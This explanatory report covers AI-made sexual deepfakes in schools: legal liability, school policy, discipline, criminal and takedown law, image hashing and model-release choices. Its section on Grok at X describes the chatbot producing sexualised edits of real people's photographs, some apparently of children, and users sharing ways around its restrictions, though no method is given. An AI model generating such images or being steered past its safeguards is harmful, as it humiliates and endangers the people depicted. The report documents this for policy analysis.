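| The school received federal money | The families cite E-Rate, which subsidises schools' internet service, and the Paycheck Protection Program, a pandemic loan scheme that ended in 2021 |
| An official who could act knew of the harassment | The school received a tip, but it may argue that a tip the boy denied is not knowledge |
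| The school had control over the harasser and the setting | The boys were its students, but they used their own accounts and a private chat |
| The harassment was severe, pervasive and offensive enough to deprive the victim of education | There were hundreds of images and girls struggled in class afterwards, but most knew nothing until May 2024 |
| The response was clearly unreasonable | The families allege one interview and no report; the school says it investigated and reported its findings |

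The families may have the most trouble with the third and fourth rows, because the law developed from cases in which a victim met her harasser face to face, whereas these pictures were secret for months. Their best reply is probably that the boys kept making images after the tip, so more girls became victims while the school did nothing effective. The families are also suing for negligence, which requires showing only that the school owed the girls a duty of care and fell short of it.

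Two other cases suggest how such claims fare. A law bulletin from the University of Pittsburgh (2025) describes a suit over a boy who repeatedly assaulted a girl at an elementary school and rode the same bus with her every day. The principal allegedly knew that he tended to assault girls and did nothing, although the district could have suspended him, put monitors on the bus or separated the two children. The court allowed the claim to proceed, but at that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true. Law360's *Mich. Jury Rejects Student's Title IX Claim* reports that in July 2026 a jury took less than two hours to agree that a school district had known about a student's harassment but decide that it was not severe and pervasive enough.

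A school that escapes liability may therefore still have treated a victim badly. The legal test determines who pays damages and is a poor guide for a counsellor deciding how to respond.

### How prepared schools are

In the Center for Democracy & Technology's 2024 survey, 60% of teachers had not heard of their school or district sharing any policy on real or fake non-consensual intimate imagery, according to 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows*. Some of those schools may have had a policy, but one that teachers don't know about is little use when a student reports abuse. The researchers also found that schools were more likely to act, and their staff, students and parents were better informed, once they had dealt with a case. The first victims at many schools are therefore likely to get less help than later ones.

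At the time of the Louisiana case, the school district taught about online bullying from a 2018 curriculum, written before nudification apps existed. Teachers don't seem to have caught up since. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey by Education Week's research centre, which found that many educators still didn't know much about the risk.

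### New policies and lessons

Illinois has gone further than most states. A law passed in July 2025 treats AI deepfakes as a form of cyberbullying, and schools had until 1 July 2026 to update their policies, set out discipline and teach students about the misuse of AI. Krause's school added definitions of AI, deepfakes and likeness, partly so that nobody could argue that the old rules did not apply. Another principal, Arwen Lyp, did not change her school's wording because she thinks "cyberbullying" already covers deepfakes. She may be right about the law, but her policy gives no extra help to a teacher who hears about a fake nude.

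Woelfel thinks a policy should list punishments but also explain what a deepfake is, name the adults who take reports, set out support for victims and point to services that can take images down. Banerji (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*, quotes her example of a sentence missing from policies: "Here is who you report something like this to." At Buffalo Grove High School in Illinois, an associate principal takes these reports.

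The same school's principal, Jeff Wardle, plans a training session on deepfakes for all students and wants the school's police officer to cover the legal consequences. He links the lessons to values such as kindness and bravery, and hopes students will tell each other to stop. He also intends to give parents the names of common AI apps. Naming them is reasonable at a parents' meeting but would be unwise at a student assembly, because some students might then look for the apps.

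Unlike lessons on the law, lessons on consent teach a boy to consider whether a classmate agreed to what he is doing with her photograph. This matters because most teenagers already know that making a fake nude is illegal. The judge in the Almendralejo case made similar lessons part of the boys' sentence. British child safety experts also want schools to remove identifiable photographs of pupils from their websites, mainly to keep the photographs from blackmailers.

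Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these measures reduces the number of fakes or gets victims help sooner. Researchers could poll students in Illinois and in a similar state without such a law, before and after the Illinois law took effect. If 12% of students had heard of a sexual deepfake at school and the policy cut this to 9%, a study would need about 1,600 students in each state for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more in practice, because students at one school tend to hear about the same case. Better reporting could also raise the share who have heard of a deepfake at first, so the researchers should ask victims separately whom they told and what happened next.

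### Punishment and repair

Schools usually punish students severely when they catch them sharing sexual deepfakes. In the 2024 survey, 71% of teachers said that students who were caught were referred to the police, expelled or suspended for more than three days. That figure probably comes from at most about 110 teachers, since few had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school.

Students are harsher than parents on sexual deepfakes. Among students, 42% did not think jail was too severe for sharing one, while only 17% of parents approved of referring a first offender to the police and 27% approved of referring a second offender. The questions differ, so the gap is not exact, but many students clearly accept strict punishment too.

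Schools have good reasons to be strict. A girl should not have to sit in class with a boy who made pornography of her, and excluding him gives her some time at school without him. A light penalty also leads others to think the school does not take the abuse seriously. The teacher called Casey, whose school treated a fake of her as an offence like vaping, is thinking of leaving the profession.

The objections to severe punishment are mostly practical. Expelling a boy does not delete the pictures, and he can keep sharing them from home. Severe penalties deter only students who expect to be caught, and few do. Such penalties may also discourage reports, because a student who thinks a friend could go to jail may delete the picture and say nothing. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that a "hyperfocus" on serious consequences does not relieve schools of their duty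 to deal with the harassment itself.

Wardle's alternative is to add repair to punishment. Before a suspended student returns to class, he holds "reentry meetings" where the students involved talk to each other. He wants to hold them even when the police are involved, so that the maker understands the damage. This could work for a 13-year-old who made one picture on a dare and is ashamed of it. It would suit the Lancaster case poorly, because neither boy had apologised and a girl told the court that one of them had faked sympathy with his victims. A girl in that position has good reason to doubt an apology, and a school should never make her sit through one before she can return to her normal timetable.

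Schools can resolve much of the disagreement by separating protection from punishment. Calling the police and keeping the maker away from the victim protect her, so neither should wait for a decision on the penalty. The length of an exclusion can depend on the maker's age, how many images he made, whether he shared them and whether he helped to get them deleted. The case for education is strongest for a student who made one picture and admitted it, since he will probably be back among the same classmates within weeks.

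## Criminal law, removal of images and lawsuits

When a school calls the police about a fake nude, the possible charges depend first on the age of the person in the picture. American law treats a fake of a 15-year-old girl far more severely than a fake of her teacher. In some states, a man who makes a fake of the teacher and keeps it to himself commits no crime.

### Makers and sharers in the United States

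Federal CSAM law covers pictures altered to make an identifiable child appear to be engaged in "sexually explicit conduct". In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images of children who do not exist but left in place the rule on altered pictures of real children. Producing one of these altered pictures in order to distribute it carries up to 15 years in prison.

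Sexually explicit conduct includes a lascivious display of the genitals, but a picture that only shows a child naked may not qualify, so lawyers can argue about whether a nudification app's output does. States, which handle nearly all cases against minors, have their own definitions. In Lancaster, prosecutors charged the boys under Pennsylvania law with manufacturing "morphed" images, which the state's Office of Attorney General defines as a child's picture combined with a virtual or adult image that shows nudity or sexual activity. Because making the images was itself the offence, the boys could not defend themselves by saying they had kept them in a private chat.

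State laws protect adults less evenly. Texas, for example, punishes people who produce or distribute sexual deepfake videos, while Minnesota's 2023 law on sexual deepfakes covers only distribution.

In May 2025, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a US federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the picture is real or a "digital forgery". The Act also covers threats to publish such a picture, including those made by blackmailers.

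| Conduct | Maximum if an adult is shown | Maximum if a minor is shown |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real or fake picture | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real picture | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a fake | 18 months | 30 months |
| Making a fake without publishing it | No offence under this Act | No offence under this Act, though CSAM law may apply |

If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publication harmed her or was meant to. If she is a minor, they must prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade her, or to arouse someone. A boy who says he posted the picture as a joke may still have meant to humiliate her, since that is usually the point of the joke. A court must also order a convicted person to pay restitution and give up any equipment used in the crime, which for most teenagers would be a phone.

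Two of the Act's terms could leave out many school cases. A forgery counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture, so a crude fake may not be covered even if everyone in the class recognises the girl. The Act also does not define "publish". Victoria Killion, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, notes in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) that a court could decide that sending a picture to one person in a direct message is not publishing it. One federal court has taken a broader view of publishing when considering Twitter's private messages, though under a different law. Judges may also read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Showing a picture to a friend on the school bus is even less likely to count as publishing.

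The Act does not apply to images that count as CSAM, which are covered by stricter law. It exempts people who share an image in good faith to report it or to help the person shown, but a student who forwards CSAM to a counsellor can't rely on that exemption. Schools therefore have another reason to tell students to report what they saw without sending the image.

### The first federal cases

In April 2026 James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, became, prosecutors believe, the first person convicted under the Act. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, Strahler harassed at least six women with real and fabricated nudes between December 2024 and June 2025. He sent fabricated videos of one woman to her co-workers. He demanded nude pictures from the women's mothers and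 threatened to circulate fakes of their daughters if they refused. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone.

404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026) reports that a court sentenced Strahler to 15 years in September. The sentence is a poor guide to the penalties available under the Act, because he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The Act's maximum for a fake of an adult is two years, and the Act was in force for only the last few weeks of his campaign.

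The government has also used the Act against websites. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized domains that had published fabricated nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The campaign group NCOSE, in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), calls these the first domain seizures under the Act. In most school cases, the pictures were never on a website that anybody could seize.

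No agency seems to publish a count of prosecutions for sexual deepfakes across the United States. South Korea's police figures are far more complete.

### Which countries punish making an image

All four countries in the table punish people who make sexual images of real children, including fakes. They differ more on adults.

| Country | Making a fake of an adult | Sharing it | Youngest age for criminal charges |
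|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal offence; some states punish it | Up to 2 years under federal law | Varies by state; some have no minimum |
| England and Wales | An offence since February 2026 | Up to 2 years if the sharer meant to cause distress or sought sexual gratification | 10 |
| South Korea | Up to 7 years, even if the maker never meant to share it | Up to 7 years | 14 |
| Australia | No federal offence; some states, including Victoria and New South Wales, punish it | Up to 6 years, or 7 if the sender also made it | 10 under federal law |

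South Korea also punishes people who possess or watch a sexual deepfake, with up to three years in prison. Legislators added this penalty in 2024, after the discovery of the Telegram rooms, where most members only watched. Until then, prosecutors had to prove that a maker intended to distribute the picture, which many suspects could deny because the police had found only files on a phone.

The main practical argument for making it an offence to create synthetic images of this kind is that the police often know whose phone held a picture but can't show who sent it to whom, particularly when the app deletes messages. Such an offence also covers people who never show their images to anyone, although the police will rarely find them.

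The main argument against making it an offence to create a fake is that the criminal law should not cover what a person does alone and shows to nobody. Most legal systems do not punish private drawings of adults or fantasies about them. But a realistic fake is a file that can leak, as the Lancaster boys' pictures did, and the woman it shows cannot control how carefully its maker stores it. Legislators therefore have more reason to punish making a realistic fake than making a drawing, and they can set a lower penalty for cases where nobody else saw it.

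### The duty to remove an image within 48 hours

The Take It Down Act also requires platforms to remove a picture within 48 hours of receiving a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has enforced these requirements since 19 May 2026.

The person shown, or somebody acting for them such as a parent, has to send a written request containing:

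- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information for the platform to find the picture
- a short statement that they believe in good faith that it was published without consent, with any relevant details
- a way to contact them.

A victim does not need a police report or a lawyer to request the removal of an image under the Take It Down Act. The FTC says in its guide for businesses that the Act also protects people without an account on the platform, so platforms should make it easy for them to send a request. It recommends giving every request a tracking number so that the victim, the platform and the police can be sure they are discussing the same picture.

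The second requirement on the list is the hardest to meet in a school case. A girl who has heard that her picture is in a group chat can't say where it is, because she isn't in the chat. If another student tells her, the platform may reply that a private chat is not publication, and a company that encrypts its chats can't look inside them. The FTC's guide lists messaging services among the covered platforms and messages among the places where pictures may appear, but the Act excludes email and does nothing about copies saved on phones.

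The Act also leaves a gap for repeat uploads. Cropping a picture or adding a caption produces a copy that is no longer identical, and the Act doesn't clearly require a platform to watch for new uploads after it has dealt with a request. The FTC asks platforms only to "consider" technology that would stop a removed picture from reappearing. A victim may therefore have to send a new request, and wait up to another 48 hours, each time somebody posts a slightly different version.

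Killion raised a more basic doubt about whether the removal duty covers fakes at all. The criminal part of the Act mentions both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the part on removal mentions only the first. A court might conclude that Congress left forgeries out on purpose. The FTC is probably right that the duty covers both, because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

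### Enforcement so far

Just before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies to remind them of the duty, including Discord, Snapchat, TikTok and Meta, whose services appear in many of the school cases. The FTC then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, because the companies appeared to have no process for removal requests. The FTC said in the letters that they were not a formal determination that the companies had broken the law. Each violation can cost a company up to $53,088.

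A duty to remove pictures does little against these companies. Their tools usually give the fake directly to the user, who saves it and sends it through another service, so the company's site may have nothing for the victim to ask it to remove. The letters may still help, because the FTC would have a simple case against a company that ignores them.

A victim can complain to the FTC if a platform hasn't removed an image after 48 hours, according to the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The Act doesn't let her sue the platform herself, so enforcement depends largely on how many complaints the agency takes up. By early December 2026 there was no sign that it had sued any platform under the Act.

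### The objection that platforms will remove too much

Under the Take It Down Act, a platform risks a penalty if it leaves up a picture it should have removed, but is immune from claims if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. Killion reports the objection that users have no way to challenge the removal of their lawful pictures. American copyright law, which also has a takedown system, lets the person who posted the material send a counter-notice and makes people who knowingly send false notices liable for damages. The Take It Down Act has neither protection. Somebody could use it to remove a news photograph, a performer's own work or pictures that a former partner chose to post of herself.

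The removal duty and the crime share one definition of an intimate picture, so the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, goes too far when it argues that the duty covers potentially any image with intimate or sexual content. But the duty lacks the conditions that narrow the crime. In an adult case, a prosecutor must show that the picture is not a matter of public concern and that the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in public or commercially, while somebody asking for removal needs to show neither. Critics also object to how the bill passed. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, describes minimal debate and virtually no public process.

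A rough calculation suggests that platforms have little reason to check doubtful requests, whether enforcement is strict or lax. Suppose a platform thinks a request has a one in a hundred chance of being valid. If the FTC penalised every failure in full, ignoring the request would cost the platform about $531 on average, while removing the picture would cost almost nothing, so the platform would have an incentive to remove everything. If the FTC penalised one failure in a thousand, ignoring the request would cost about 53 cents on average, which is less than paying somebody to look at the picture, so the platform would have an incentive to ignore requests.

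Platforms could show which of these is happening by publishing how many requests they receive, how many they grant and how many come from people who do not appear in the image. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* (2026) called for such figures on the day the duty took effect. Without them, the critics' warnings and the supporters' praise are guesses about how platforms behave.

The courts may settle part of the argument. Killion expects that a judge could apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass, because the Act restricts speech based on its content. The highest courts of six states have upheld their own laws against sharing intimate pictures, mostly under that test, but those laws did not require platforms to remove the pictures. Platforms might also argue that Section 230, which protects them from many claims over what users post, shields them from FTC enforcement.

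Platforms could answer much of the objection without slowing removal by hiding a picture at once, telling the person who posted it, and restoring it if that person shows that it is lawful. A student who has posted a fake nude of a classmate would be very unlikely to contest the removal.

### Blocking known images without storing them

Image-matching services let victims act before a picture appears on a platform. StopNCII serves adults, and NCMEC's Take It Down serves people whose pictures show them under 18, even if they are now older. NCMEC's service, which is separate from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, is available in more than 30 languages, according to the Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*.

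The victim selects the picture on her phone or computer, which calculates its digital fingerprint, called a hash. Only the hash leaves the device, so nobody at the service sees the picture. This matters a lot to a 14-year-old who can't bear to have another adult look at it.

For still pictures, StopNCII uses a method called PDQ, which Meta made public in 2019. PDQ shrinks the picture to a grey square of 64 by 64 points and measures its broad patterns of light and dark. It then records whether each of 256 measurements is above or below the median, giving a string of 256 ones and zeros. Resizing or compressing a picture changes only a few of these digits. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 places if each digit were random, and companies typically count two pictures as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer.

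This tolerance makes PDQ more useful than the Act's rule on identical copies, but heavy cropping, mirroring the image or making a new fake can defeat it. Victims also need a copy of the image, which many of the girls in the school cases never had. Police who seize a phone could help by hashing every image of a victim and passing on the hashes, with her agreement.

The service never receives the picture, which protects victims' privacy but also means it can't tell whether somebody has submitted a hash of a lawful photograph they dislike. Companies therefore need to look at a match before they treat it as abuse.

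### Suing the person who made it

In 2022 Congress gave victims a federal right to sue people who disclose their intimate pictures without consent. Killion explains that it is unsettled whether that right covers fakes. In February 2024, a girl at Westfield High School sued a classmate partly under this law, seeking $150,000 for each disclosure.

The DEFIANCE Act would settle the question. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but the House had not voted by 17 November, when Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). If the House doesn't act before its December break, the bill would have to start again in the next Congress, according to Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*.

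Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), on a website that tracks politicians' positions, summarises the bill's main terms. Victims could sue anybody who knowingly made a sexual deepfake of them, shared it, asked for and received it, or held it intending to share it. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake is linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Labelling the picture as fake would be no defence. Victims would have 10 years from discovering the picture or turning 18, whichever is later, so a girl targeted at 14 could sue until she was at least 28. Courts could let victims use a pseudonym.

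Fight for the Future supports this bill, although it joined EFF in a letter of concern about the Take It Down Act. The two positions are consistent because, in a lawsuit, a judge reviews the evidence and the person who posted the picture can respond.

Victims can already sue for defamation in some cases. They must show that someone was at fault in communicating to others a false statement of fact about them that damaged their reputation. A fake nude that passes for real can meet that test, since it falsely implies that the woman posed for it. If everybody knows the picture is fake, it may imply nothing false, even though it still humiliates her. A recording such as the Pikesville clip fits defamation much better, because its whole effect depends on people believing it.

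Many victims would win a judgment they could not collect. Few 14-year-olds have the money to pay damages, and American parents are generally not liable for a child's wrongs just because they are the parents. Most states make parents pay for some of the harm their child causes deliberately, but usually only up to a low limit. Pennsylvania's limit is $1,000 for each person injured and $2,500 in total, which would give the 60 Lancaster victims about $42 each. A victim's family can seek more by proving that the offender's parents were negligent, for example because they knew about the app and did nothing. Spanish law makes parents share liability with their child, but the Almendralejo judgment awarded the girls no damages.

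A lawsuit is more promising against an adult with a salary, such as a colleague who makes fakes of the people he works with. It also lets the victim's lawyers demand records, which may matter more to her than the money if she wants to know who has the picture.

### Why voice fakes fall between these laws

None of the sexual-image laws, including the Take It Down Act and CSAM law, applied to the Pikesville clip, because it was an audio recording with no sexual content. Prosecutors therefore relied on other offences, such as stalking and disrupting school activities. Those offences cover some of the recording's effects, but a forger who got his boss dismissed with less disruption might have committed neither.

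Some states have since passed broader laws. In 2025, New Jersey and Pennsylvania made it a crime to create or use deceptive AI-generated media, including audio, for harmful purposes. These laws fit Darien's conduct more closely because they address the forgery and the intent behind it.

The US Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026. The bill would make platforms remove AI-made replicas that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). It would create the first federal right over replicas of a person's voice and likeness, and platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026).

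Removal rules are riskier for recordings of speech than for nude images. A platform can remove a nude image without deciding whether it is real, because publishing a real or fake one without consent is wrong. Whether to remove a recording depends on whether it is real, which took police three months to determine at Pikesville. A manager whom an employee secretly recorded making real threats could call the clip a fake and demand its removal. Labeling the clip to say that the person denies the words, and removing it only if an independent analysis finds it fake, would do less damage to honest whistleblowers than removing it on request.

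### Whether to prosecute 13- and 14-year-olds

The best reason to involve the police is that police and courts can do things a school can't, which matters even if the eventual penalty is light. Discord, for example, would not have given its chat records to Lancaster Country Day School. A court can also order a boy to stay away from his victims after school hours.

A court finding also gives victims official confirmation that a crime took place. Girls who have heard adults call the pictures a rumour or a prank may value this more than any punishment. At Lancaster, dozens of victims and relatives attended the hearing or sent statements to the prosecutors.

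Deterrence is a weaker reason. Few makers expect to be caught, and most already know that it is illegal. Sharing is probably easier to deter, because everybody who receives the picture is a possible witness. A boy who would make a fake regardless may hesitate to post it to 30 people if he knows that sharing it is a crime.

CSAM laws apply the same offence label to a 14-year-old as to an adult abuser. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General notes that juvenile justice emphasises rehabilitation, and the Lancaster boys got six months' probation for 59 felonies. But the offence can stay on a juvenile's record after the sentence ends if a court doesn't erase it. The federal minimum for sex-offender registration covers only juveniles aged 14 or over who commit the most serious sexual assaults, and some states can register juveniles for a wider range of offences. Pennsylvania's highest court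 ruled against lifetime registration for juveniles in 2014, so some American teenagers would face a harsher system than the Lancaster boys did.

Some victims may also keep quiet to protect the classmate who made the images, particularly if he is a friend, as one of the Lancaster boys was. A girl may also fear that other students will blame her for his arrest. American school staff usually have to report suspected abuse, so she can't tell a counsellor first and decide about the police later. Most of the teenage victims in Thorn's survey had not gone to the police, but nobody has measured how many held back to protect a classmate.

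The alternatives to prosecution also have problems. Police in England can record that a child committed an offence and close the case when a prosecution would not be in the public interest. They use this option mainly for teenagers who share pictures of themselves, and it would be an inadequate response to a boy with 350 images of his classmates. Experts interviewed in *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying* (Banerji, 2026) argue that efforts to punish people who make deepfakes have outweighed prevention and help for victims. That is a good reason to spend more on help, but the police may still have to find the images before anyone can get them deleted.

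Prosecutors can reduce the harm to young offenders by choosing lesser charges. For a boy who made one fake at 13, admitted it and handed over his phone, a harassment charge or a supervised programme without a court record is enough. A boy who made hundreds, shared them or continued after a warning should face the more serious charge, which should be erased on a fixed date if he doesn't reoffend. Victims should hear about these options before they give a statement, because a girl may stay silent if she believes that reporting a friend can only end in a felony record for him.

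In Spain, Germany and South Korea, a 13-year-old who makes a fake nude is below the age of criminal responsibility and cannot be prosecuted, though a family court or child welfare agency can still act. His victims may have only two legal tools that work straight away, a removal request and a hash of the image, and neither requires them to name him.

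## Decisions about releasing models and giving access to tools

Schools and courts respond after a boy has made a fake nude of a classmate. Whether he can make one depends on earlier decisions, such as which pictures a developer uses to train a model and whether an app store approves the app. Those decisions can do more to stop a teenager who uses a ready-made app than to stop an adult who runs a model on his own computer.

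### What goes into the training data

In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion online images, contained links to over a thousand pictures that child protection groups had confirmed as child sexual abuse material. Developers had already used the index to train popular image models. LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled it, took it offline, then published a cleaned version in August 2024, but models trained on the old one stayed in use.

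Developers can find known CSAM in training data by comparing each picture's hash with lists that child protection groups keep. They should do this whatever its effect on the model, because every such picture records a real child's abuse. But a model that has never seen CSAM can still produce it by combining what it has learned about naked adults and about children. Ding and colleagues point to models that could generate CSAM even after their developers filtered the training data.

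A developer can go further and filter all nudity out of the training data. Stability AI did this for the second version of its open-weight image model, released in November 2022. Users complained that the new version drew bodies badly, and within weeks the company published an update with a looser filter. The filtering also had no effect on the first version, which many people had already downloaded and kept using.

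People can also retrain a filtered model on the kind of pictures its developer left out. Filtering sometimes still works after this. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute removed texts about dangerous biology before training a language model, and the model still had little knowledge of the subject after long retraining. Filtering is less promising for nudity, because pornography is much easier to collect than expert biology texts.

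The Stanford researchers could inspect LAION-5B because it was public, but most companies keep their training data private. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, mentions an accusation that the developer of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, trained it on CSAM. The accusation is unproved, and outsiders can't check it without the training data.

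### Whether to release the weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the controls that hosting provides and can't get the copies back. The filter on an open-weight image model is often a separate program that checks pictures before showing them, and people who run their own copy don't have to use it. Critics of open release can also point to thousands of modified versions that users have made to generate sexual images.

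Defenders of open release reply that the tools already exist. By 2019 a program could make a fake nude from one photograph, so they ask how much harm the next release would add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues called this added harm the "marginal risk" in a 2024 paper on open models and found that most research on misuse had not measured it. Open release also lets small companies and universities build on a good model without depending on a few large firms, and researchers can use open models to study abuse. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of fakes on X, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou of Delft University of Technology ran an open-weight model on their own computers so they didn't have to send pictures of victims to an outside company.

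Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that at least two leading nudification sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as an open-weight one from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is weak evidence of which model the sites used, because the label is their own. The Delft researchers also used an Alibaba model, so the company's open releases seem to have helped both the nudification trade and the people studying it.

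The open release of a model also affects teenagers who make fakes with an app, although they never handle the model's weights. When somebody releases a better model, the app's operator can switch to it, and the teenager gets a more convincing fake without any extra effort. A store, an advertiser or a court can still cut off the app, but they cannot stop an adult from using his own copy of the model.

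A model that edits still pictures slightly better adds little for an adult who can already download one, but a model with a new ability adds more. Ding and colleagues say that users are now tuning open-weight video models to make sexual fakes, as they did with image models. Developers should therefore compare each model with what people can already download, and test in particular whether it can sexualise a photograph of a real person.

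The comparison may turn out to be wrong, and only a hosted model lets the developer correct the mistake. This is a good reason to offer a model with new abilities as a hosted service first, watch how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Researchers and small firms would lose some months of access. That loss seems justified for a model that can turn a school photograph into an explicit video, but not for one that only draws slightly better landscapes.

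### Grok on X

A hosted model is safer only if its provider uses the controls it has. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, integrated Grok into X in December 2024. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which Virginia's attorney general alleges that Grok offered image generation and editing to all users from December 2025. A user could reply to somebody's photograph, mention Grok and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same public thread.

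Fontana and colleagues explain how making fakes on X differs from using a nudification app. Earlier makers had to find a tool, get a photograph of the target, make the fake in private and then post it somewhere else. On X the photograph was often there already, and a fake made in a public thread was published immediately, unlike the Lancaster boys' pictures. The woman it shows may find it under her own post.

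The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the new year, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group scaled these figures up from a sample, so the true numbers could be lower or higher, although Vergnolle writes that "at least" 23,000 images appeared to show children. The group's definition of sexualised included people in swimwear, and it did not establish how many of the images were edits of real photographs.

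On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical restrictions meant to stop people from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. A developer that had published the model's weights could never have changed every copy. However, a company can remove such restrictions as quickly as it adds them, and outsiders may not notice until somebody tests the service again.

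Virginia's lawsuit alleges that the January changes did much less than X said. It argues that limiting the feature to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable" and that people could still make such pictures through Grok's separate app and website. It also says that Grok had standing instructions to "assume good intent", and that the companies were slow to act when users openly shared ways around the limits.

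xAI is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. The company says that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok, and that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". In June 2026, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that WIRED had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website.

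### What the study of X found

Fontana and colleagues collected public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March 2026. Ten accounts they had set up visited the page of Grok's replies at random times and saved the newest ones. This produced about two million conversations, including 51,477 in which Grok had made an image. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of these.

An open-weight model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok seemed to have made it. One researcher checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the full sample. Excluding the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture, the share is 2.94%.

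The true share could be higher. X or its users may have deleted some of the worst pictures before the researchers could look at them. If all 1,436 conversations with missing pictures had been abusive, the share would be 5.8%. The model also missed some cases. Three researchers labelled 200 conversations, including 100 that the model had not flagged, and its score suggests that it missed one case. At that rate, it would have missed about 470 cases among the more than 47,000 unflagged conversations, and the share would be 4%. One miss is too few for a precise correction, but it makes "about 3%" look more like a minimum.

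The January changes didn't end the abuse. Fontana and colleagues found confirmed cases throughout the five weeks they studied, all of which came after the changes, and on several days these cases made up more than 4% of image conversations. The study can't show whether the changes reduced the abuse because it has no earlier figure for comparison.

The cases came from 839 users, about 4.2% of those who had asked for images. Nine of these users accounted for a fifth of the cases, about 34 each, while 669 appeared only once. If X had permanently suspended each user after the first confirmed request, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%), assuming nobody came back with a new account. Suspending repeat offenders is worthwhile, but more than half of the cases were a user's first in the sample, and only a check before Grok posted the picture could have stopped those.

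Most requests were for changes to clothing. About 60% asked for something more revealing, 54% for a sexualised outfit, and 42% for Grok to remove clothes or show more of the body. Many conversations fit more than one category. Filtering only for nudity would therefore miss many of the pictures, and filtering for explicit words would miss requests that sound innocent without the photograph.

About 81% of the people shown appeared to be women or girls. The model classed 23% of them as private individuals, but its labels for public roles matched the researchers' own in only 52% of a test sample. The researchers think the 23% is probably too low because the model put some private people in other categories. It may also have classed some public figures as private, so it is safest to conclude only that a substantial minority were private people.

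The researchers had asked X for data in late 2025 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on large online platforms. X refused, so they used their own accounts, which probably broke the platform's rules. Independent researchers usually need the provider's cooperation to gather evidence about a hosted model, and a provider has little reason to cooperate if it has something to hide.

### How governments responded to Grok

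Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. That month Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X, and the European Commission opened another under the Digital Services Act. The act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents that suggest Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

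The European Commission had not announced a decision by 3 December 2026. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission can't enforce the law in a case about CSAM, it will struggle with content whose harm is more disputable. That seems right, but the Grok case shows that public pressure can work much faster, since X made its two changes within a few weeks of the feature's release and more than ten months before any ruling.

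American states have relied on consumer law. On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX, SpaceXSI and related companies. Virginia accuses them of misleading consumers about their safeguards and asks for $2,500 for each wilful violation. Clubic reports that SpaceX, in documents for its stock market listing, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

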